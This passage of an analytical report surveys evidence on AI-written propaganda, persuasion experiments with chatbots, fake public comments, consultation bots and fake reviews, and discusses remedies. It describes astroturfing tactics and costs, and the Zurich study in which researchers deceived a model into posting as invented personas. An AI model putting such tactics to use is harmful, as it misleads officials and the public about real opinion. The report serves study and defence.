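The first large test used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles from real covert campaigns by Russia and Iran with articles GPT-3 wrote to make the same points, in a survey of about 8,200 Americans. Of people who hadn't read an article on a subject, 24% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or threw out the worst drafts, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals by some measures.

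The DCWeekly survey tested articles that a real operation had published. Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site adopted AI and ten from afterwards, and showed them to 880 Americans, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each article's main claim, then how credible they found the site.

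Both sets of articles substantially increased agreement. The older articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-assisted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the site's credibility almost identically in both cases and were no less willing to share the AI-assisted articles. The operators could therefore publish far more articles without any measurable loss of quality.

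A survey of this size could miss a small difference, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that the two are equal. The later articles were also often rewrites of stories by human journalists, so the comparison isn't strictly between a person and a model. The more serious limit in both surveys is that researchers paid people to read the articles, whereas most people who see a propaganda article while scrolling don't open it.

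Newer experiments test conversations instead of articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short message from one. Training the models further for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and giving them better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate.

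In a similar experiment before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved people who leaned towards Donald Trump about four points in her direction on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for a political message, although it wouldn't change most people's vote. David Rand of Cornell University and others ran the experiment, which Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*.

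These results don't apply directly to fake crowds. Participants had agreed to talk to an AI for several minutes. A persona commenting on a stranger's post would first have to get a reply and then keep the person interested. The AI also persuaded people one at a time with facts and arguments, without giving the false impression that many others agreed.

### Does a crowd persuade more than its arguments?

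In their 2021 test of fake crowds, Zerback and colleagues showed some of their 2,353 German participants pro-Russian comments under news posts. The comments shifted participants' opinions and made them less certain of their views. Warning people beforehand worked only if the warning rebutted the specific arguments the comments would make, and the effect had faded two weeks later. A platform would find this hard to use, because it would have to predict each campaign's arguments and keep repeating the warnings.

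Comments like these contain arguments as well as signs of popularity, so comparing people who saw them with people who didn't can't show which of the two was persuasive. To separate the effects, researchers would have to show everyone the same five arguments, attributed to one person for some participants and to five people for others. If the five-person version persuaded more, the difference would be the effect of apparent popularity.

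Votes contain no arguments, so they are a cleaner test of whether apparent popularity sways people. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with a social news site to give randomly chosen new comments a single fake upvote or downvote. A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Other users largely corrected the fake downvotes. The upvote effect appeared under political stories but not under some other subjects. But voting on a comment is a small commitment, and the experiment didn't measure whether readers changed their minds about politics.

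Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They did not tell users about the experiment or ask for their consent. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For others, a model guessed a user's age, gender, politics and other traits from past posts and tailored the argument to them. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's stated views three to six times as often as human ones.

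The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users learned about the experiment only when the researchers told the moderators afterwards. The researchers had falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The team later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. After protests from the moderators and a legal threat from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish.

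The result would be striking if it held up, but it never went through peer review. Users of r/changemyview award a "delta" to comments that change their view, so the forum attracts people who are willing to be persuaded and to say so. A model that writes longer, more polite and more thorough answers would do well there. Each comment was also a single voice making its case, so the experiment is better evidence about personas than about manufactured consensus.

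This study may have been the closest anyone has come to measuring what hidden AI personas do in a real community, but its method was unacceptable. An ethical version would need participants' consent, and they would then know that some of the accounts may be fake.

Simulations avoid the ethical problem, and researchers can add any number of AI accounts and see whether the other users' stated opinions change. But those other users are usually models too, as in the experiment by Orlando and colleagues described earlier, and models trained to follow instructions may agree with a crowd more or less readily than people do.

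The best evidence on an actual troll farm suggests that it did little to sway people. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans before and after the 2016 election and checked which posts from the Internet Research Agency had appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, mostly people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The survey was too small to rule out very small effects, and it covered one platform in one election, when people still wrote the posts. Still, it suggests that even a well-funded operation can mostly reach people who already agree with it.

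### Is content or attention the limit?

Sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that false stories were already plentiful before language models, and that most people see few of them because they get their news elsewhere. The minority who seek out false stories already find plenty, so more of them, or better ones, would change little. The low Breakout scores and the comments that nobody answered fit this view. So does Graphika's finding that operations have become faster and larger, although researchers had expected AI to make them more sophisticated and deceptive.

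Their opponents reply that reach depends partly on what an account does. If a persona gives thoughtful answers under a journalist's posts, the journalist's followers will see them, and a persona that stays in a community for months may gain followers of its own. Schroeder and colleagues base their prediction about AI swarms on this kind of steady presence. Before language models, each such persona would have taken hours of skilled work every week.

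Linvill told NPR that AI had made the Iranian operators' articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to manage a few years earlier. This put the articles in front of audiences the operators couldn't otherwise have reached, so the sceptics' argument that quality doesn't matter is too strong, at least for operations that have to persuade an editor or other gatekeeper. The argument remains much more plausible for mass comments, which don't have to get past one.

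Other operators have begun targeting people who already have followers. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI described China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer whose content criticised the United States, a tactic it called apparently novel. If the praise persuaded the influencer to make more such content, a dozen fake fans could affect what thousands of real followers saw. But OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity. The Mojahedin's copy of a real activist on Telegram shows that a model can hold private political conversations without being noticed, but nobody outside the group knows what those conversations achieved.

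Influence campaigns may also reach people through chatbots. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated claims from the video, which investigators linked to Russia. Someone who asked a chatbot about Talarico might have come across the accusation without seeing the video or the accounts that spread it, but how many people did is unknown.

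Governments can also win attention openly, without making people believe in a crowd. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that official Iranian accounts on X received roughly 900 million views in the first fifty days of the war, with the help of jokes and Lego-style videos. Their engagement was more than thirty times what it had been in the previous fifty days, though any country at war would attract more attention than usual. The Council adds that reach doesn't necessarily mean persuasion.

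In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta takes a position between the two camps. She argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion. The evidence supports both points, and neither camp has what it would need to win the argument.

The sceptics have no study like the 2016 one for an operation that used AI. They rely heavily on operations that investigators caught, which may be the clumsy ones. Most of their evidence is about votes and opinions, so it wouldn't show whether an operation changed what people talked about or misled a politician about what voters wanted. Their opponents have good laboratory evidence that models persuade people who pay attention, but no documented case in which AI personas built a real following, stayed hidden and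 changed a community's views.

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) argues that good policy is extremely hard to make without measuring such effects. When a platform finds a network, it could measure them by hiding the network's posts from a random half of the people who would have seen them, then surveying both halves a week later. Comparing their answers would show the effect of the fake crowd in ordinary life. But the company would knowingly leave the other half exposed to manipulation, which would raise some of the same objections as the Zurich experiment.

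### What an audience is worth

If attention is the limit, cheap writing should make accounts with real audiences more valuable. The arithmetic is less simple than that. In the NATO centre's test, advertising cost about 63 euro cents per thousand views, so a view was worth roughly 0.063 cents to someone who could have bought it that way. Treating a euro as a dollar, and using Musser's 44 cents for a human-written post and 0.007 cents for one from GPT-6 Luna, the two "Fish Food" accounts compare as follows:

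| | 57 views | 150,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the views at advertising prices | 3.6 cents | $94.50 |
| Gain if a person writes the post | Loss of about 40 cents | $94.06 |
| Gain if a model writes it | 3.6 cents | $94.50 |

Writing posts for free adds 44 cents to the value of each one, whichever account publishes it. That is negligible for the large account, but it turns the small account's loss into a profit, which helps explain why operators keep posting comments that almost nobody reads. At a profit of 3.6 cents a post, the small account would need 16 posts to recover the 56-cent price of an X account that survives five weeks. A view bought through an advertisement may be worth more or less than a view of a comment, and most newly bought accounts would get fewer than 57 views.

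Once anyone can write a thousand good posts, operators should stop competing on writing and compete for the limited number of newspapers and influencers with followers who trust them, which makes large accounts more valuable. An operation that saves $21,000 a month on writers could buy 140 more posts at the $150 that the Company paid South African influencers. If many operators did this, prices should rise. This is still a prediction, because nobody has published a series of such prices from before and after 2022.

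Language models could also increase the supply of accounts with followers. The Turkish account that gained 40,000 followers by posting romantic quotations before it was sold needed only a steady flow of harmless posts, which a model can write for almost nothing. If growing such accounts becomes easy, their price may fall. A newspaper's reputation or an influencer's long relationship with followers is much harder to manufacture, so the price of using one is more likely to rise.

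## What happens to public comments, letters to officials and product reviews?

Most fake comments on social media fail because nobody sees them, but somebody in a regulator's or legislator's office has to open a letter. The letter can work without changing that reader's mind about the issue, because officials treat the number of letters, and the effort people put into them, as evidence of how many constituents care and how much. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner write that this effort has historically been a strong signal of an issue's importance. Language models weaken that signal by making letters easy to write, even if the letters persuade nobody.

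### Effort as evidence

Suppose a person writes to an official only if

v > c,

where v is the time she would give up to be heard on the subject and c is the time it takes to write a letter. An official who receives the letter can infer that v is greater than c. This is useful to know if a letter takes half an hour, and much less useful if it takes a minute.

Imagine a district of 10,000 people whose council plans to close a road. A hundred residents would each give up an hour to object, 1,900 would give up two minutes, and the rest don't care:

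| Time to write a letter | Letters received | Share from people who care a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100 | 100% |
| 1 minute, with a model's help | 2,000 | 5% |
| 1 minute, plus 2,000 fakes from an organiser | 4,000 | 2.5% |

Nobody's opinion changes between the first row and the second, and every letter in both is honest. But an official who didn't know how people had written the letters would think opposition had grown twentyfold. One who knew would discount them all, so the hundred people who care most could no longer show it by writing and would have to do something that still takes time, such as coming to a meeting.

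The effort of writing a comment was never a fair signal of how much someone cared, because writing is harder for some people than for others. A lawyer can write a good objection in ten minutes, while someone writing in a second language may need an afternoon. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that models make it easier to understand official documents, put a political view into words and deal with institutions. A model-written comment may therefore come from someone who always cared but had never managed to write in.

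The best measurements of this loss come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) compares applications on an online labour platform before and after language models arrived. Before, workers who put in more effort sent applications with a stronger written signal. In applications written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with a weaker signal, although the average signal was stronger than before at every level of effort. Effort also predicted the signal less well than before in applications written without the tool. An employer can still check a worker's references, but an official who receives 20,000 emails has no equivalent way to check them.

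### Eighteen million fake comments before ChatGPT

American federal agencies generally must invite public comments before changing a regulation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging them more. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

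The broadband industry's campaign accounted for more than 8.5 million comments. According to The Republic's *NY AG*, the industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on them, or about 49 cents each. That is close to Musser's 44 cents for a troll farm's post, but the money went to marketing firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters, not to pay for writing. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and returned profits. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but criticised them for ignoring warning signs. Like the managers of troll farms, the companies had trouble checking what they were paying for.

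A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used an automated script to submit about 7.7 million comments, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*.

So even before language models existed, anyone who could write a script could fake millions of commenters. But the fakes were easy to spot, because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total, about eight million comments. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier wrote that investigators had detected the scheme because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could now produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, generating 8.5 million differently worded comments would add about $600 to the industry's $4.2 million bill.

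In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme and submitted them to the federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted on the plan. He then told the officials and withdrew the comments. People who tried to distinguish his comments from real ones did no better than guessing.

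### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution across much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. An agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments, but the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced them to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy.

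CiviClick's chief executive had boasted that the company reached over half a million people from its own database. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, a plausible rate for a real campaign. But when the regulator's cybersecurity team asked a small sample of senders whether they had written or authorised their emails, only five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

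With only five answers, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the answers came from a random sample. The people who didn't answer may have been fake or just busy. Canary Media describes the regulator's checks as inconclusive and reports that advocates asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Neither had opened a formal investigation at the time.

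It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's website offers help with writing custom letters. If residents approved the letters, the campaign resembles the cyborg propaganda that Kunst and colleagues describe. It was still astroturfing if the people paying for it hid their role. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, did not tell the Times who had paid. If residents never saw the letters, the campaign also attributed statements to them that they had not made.

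Insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people from both sides joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents worried about cost. The emails could have mattered in a close vote, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressures.

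A smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area has firmer evidence of unauthorised letters. An AI software company sent at least 85 comments opposing a phase-out of gas water heaters. Ten people named on the comments told the San Francisco Chronicle they hadn't authorised them, according to Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026). Those denials cover about 12% of the 85 letters, so they don't establish the title's claim that all of them were fake.

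*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that Chevron had given money to the group behind the opposition to rules that would eventually affect 2.8 million homes. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules.

### Crowds that needed no writing

Some official consultations use tick-box questions, which bots can answer without a language model. In 2023 the British government asked the public about plans for a smokefree generation and restrictions on disposable vapes. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore later studied the responses. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department had classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as coming from bots.

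According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), none of the responses flagged as bots contained written text, and all but two answered only three questions. More than 99.9% of the flagged responses opposed restricting disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, 81% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but about 80% of the 27,921 responses they accepted were in favour. The department excluded the bots and the ban went ahead.

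The Guardian attributed the responses to AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore don't say what technology produced them, and a simple script could have done it. The operators made careless mistakes unrelated to the writing. Many of the responses were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses, and their data didn't fit the path a person would take through the form. The study doesn't identify who sent them.

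On Regulations.gov, the website where most American agencies collect comments, people could inflate the comment count without even a script. Until September 2026, a commenter who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* how they tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true figure was a little over 164,000.

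Actual comment numbers have grown too. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted an average of about 279,000 published comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few proposals that attract mass campaigns account for much of the total, and such proposals are becoming more common. The second period began almost seven years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain the whole increase, and the averages don't show whether growth sped up after 2022. They also exclude the net neutrality comments, which the Federal Communications Commission collected on its own system.

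### Letters to legislators

Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would answer letters written by a machine. In 2020 they chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these to generate new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, four or five each, alternating between student letters and GPT-3 letters.

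The researchers reasoned that a busy office would answer emails it believed came from real constituents and ignore those that were obviously automated. Overall, the reply rate for GPT-3's emails was only two percentage points lower than for the students'. The rates were practically identical on guns and health. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the other three issues, its emails got replies about four points less often.

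A reply is only a rough measure of whether an office believed an email was real, because the office may answer everything with a standard letter or reply to a suspected fake to be safe. The experiment also didn't test whether the emails changed how anyone voted. It does show that even GPT-3 could write emails good enough to take up an office's time.

Some of GPT-3's letters contained mistakes that showed a machine had written them. One began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Others lacked any detail about the district. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for such gaps, and thought that an operator would need a person to weed out the errors. That advice is less useful now because models have improved greatly since 2020 and a campaign could easily supply local details, as the operator of the Malaysian platform showed by loading millions of voter records.

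Kreps and Kriner recommend polls and town meetings as other ways for legislators to learn what people want. Pollsters choose whom to ask, so the number of letters an organiser can send makes no difference. Polls are worse than meetings at measuring how strongly people feel, because answering a question takes much less effort than going out on a weekday evening. But meetings favour people with free evenings, and organisers can pay people to turn up, as the Company's budget for "picket events" in Africa shows.

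### Product reviews

Shoppers read reviews partly because strangers took the trouble to write them, the same reason officials read letters. But many sites also mark reviews from confirmed buyers, and a confirmed purchase costs more to fake than the text. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) describes how Amazon sellers recruited real customers through private Facebook groups and refunded the price of the product once the customer had posted a five-star review. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews and fell after they stopped.

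If a seller refunds a reviewer for a $25 product, using a model to write the review saves about 2% of the cost, based on Musser's figure of 44 cents for a short text. Language models should therefore make the most difference where reviewers don't have to buy anything.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for this difference in 13.8 million reviews of businesses on the website Trustpilot from 2023 and 2024. They compared reviews from shortly before and after ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price, rather than trying to recognise AI writing. Trustpilot links verified reviews to a confirmed transaction, so the researchers used these as a control group and assumed that most fakes would be unverified.

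With invented numbers, suppose the average unverified rating falls from 3.00 stars to 2.90 in the week after a release, while the average verified rating falls from 4.50 to 4.48. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(2.90 − 3.00) − (4.48 − 4.50) = −0.08 stars.

Lerman and colleagues found that unverified reviews became more negative, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The effects were modest and strongest for the companies with the most and the fewest reviews. New models drove the effect rather than price cuts. That makes sense, because in March 2023 OpenAI charged 0.2 cents for 1,000 tokens, so a 100-token review already cost only a fiftieth of a cent. Review activity also surged briefly after new models came out. The researchers suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors.

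That explanation is plausible but unproven. A real customer with a grievance could also use a new model to write a complaint, which would count as an unverified one-star review. Some of the ten dates concern products of little use for writing reviews, such as a model for live voice conversation. It would also be odd for fake reviewers to react within seven days to a better model when the previous one could already write a convincing complaint.

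Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of reviews that AI writes. Lerman and colleagues say their method can't provide one, because it captures only changes around the release dates and because Trustpilot had already removed the fake reviews it detected. Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, a share that has stayed fairly stable, but this includes fakes not written by AI. Studies that classify the text of reviews disagree. One that Lerman and colleagues cite found that AI-written reviews were more positive than genuine ones, whereas the Trustpilot results suggest the opposite.

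The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and allows civil penalties. It applies whether a person or a model wrote the review, so enforcing it doesn't depend on recognising a model's style. Commission staff sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. Regulators still have to find the seller, which is harder when the seller is abroad.

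### A real crowd that looked fake

Opponents of data centres had the reverse problem in 2026, when officials doubted that they were real people, though most of them were. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon", a Chinese campaign against data centres, probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). They based comic strips on a regional newspaper's reporting about electricity prices, then posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. They also used the hashtag #datacentersuccess, although the campaign opposed data centres.

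OpenAI's finding that the foreign campaign against data centres hardly spread is fairly credible. The company needs data centres and describes them as a foundation of American technological leadership, so it had little reason to play the campaign down. Even so, once X had announced its 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, politicians spoke as though foreigners had manufactured the opposition to data centres.

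On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Only registered people could vote, and only once each, so a fake crowd could not have cast the votes. The campaign also reached so few people that it is very unlikely to have produced the result by persuading real voters. The places that held votes were probably more hostile to data centres than average, because somebody had to care enough to put the question on the ballot. But the people who had complained there plainly had many real neighbours who agreed.

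Language models can write letters at little cost, so officials can now suspect that a model wrote any letter they don't want to answer. This makes it more tempting to dismiss a real crowd like this one.

### Checking who is there

Identity checks are the most direct remedy. An agency can email each commenter a link to confirm the comment, which would stop an organiser who uses a real person's name without access to that person's inbox, but not one who can create inboxes in bulk. The US House of Representatives passed a Comment Integrity and Management Act in May 2024 (cited in *DOCKET*, 2026), but the bill did not become law that year. Asking for identity documents would stop more fakes but, as Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian, every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

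Random call-backs burden the public less because an agency contacts only a few hundred people. Suppose it contacts 200 of 20,000 commenters at random, 100 answer, and ten of those deny writing. If everyone who failed to answer was genuine, 5% of the sample was fake. If none of them was, the figure is 55%. To narrow that range, staff should telephone and write as well as email, since the five replies in Southern California gave staff there almost nothing to work with. They also need to start before the decision, while they can still act on what they find.

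Agencies can also weigh arguments instead of counting comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the substance of comments but not their number. An argument therefore deserves a single answer, even if it arrives in ten thousand copies or paraphrases. Language models can help group these comments. *DOCKET* cites a project in which the federal Office of Head Start, which runs a preschool programme, used language models to analyse comments on a proposed rule.

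This works less well if an organiser has a model produce thousands of different arguments, some with invented evidence. Generating 20,000 short comments would cost about $1.40 on GPT-6 Luna. An official who spent three minutes on each would need 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. A model could sort them faster, but it could miss an unusual comment from someone who knows something the agency doesn't. Legislators can't ignore numbers as easily as agencies can, because part of their job is to find out how many constituents want something.

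Whichever method officials choose, outsiders need some way to check it. The British health department threw out three-quarters of the responses, probably rightly, but it has not published its detection methods. It also refused to release the metadata that Maani and Gilmore needed to test its decisions, citing exemptions in freedom of information law. Publishing the metadata could expose genuine respondents and help the next operator avoid detection. An independent auditor could instead examine it in confidence, so that an official who disliked the result of a consultation could not simply declare most of the respondents fake.
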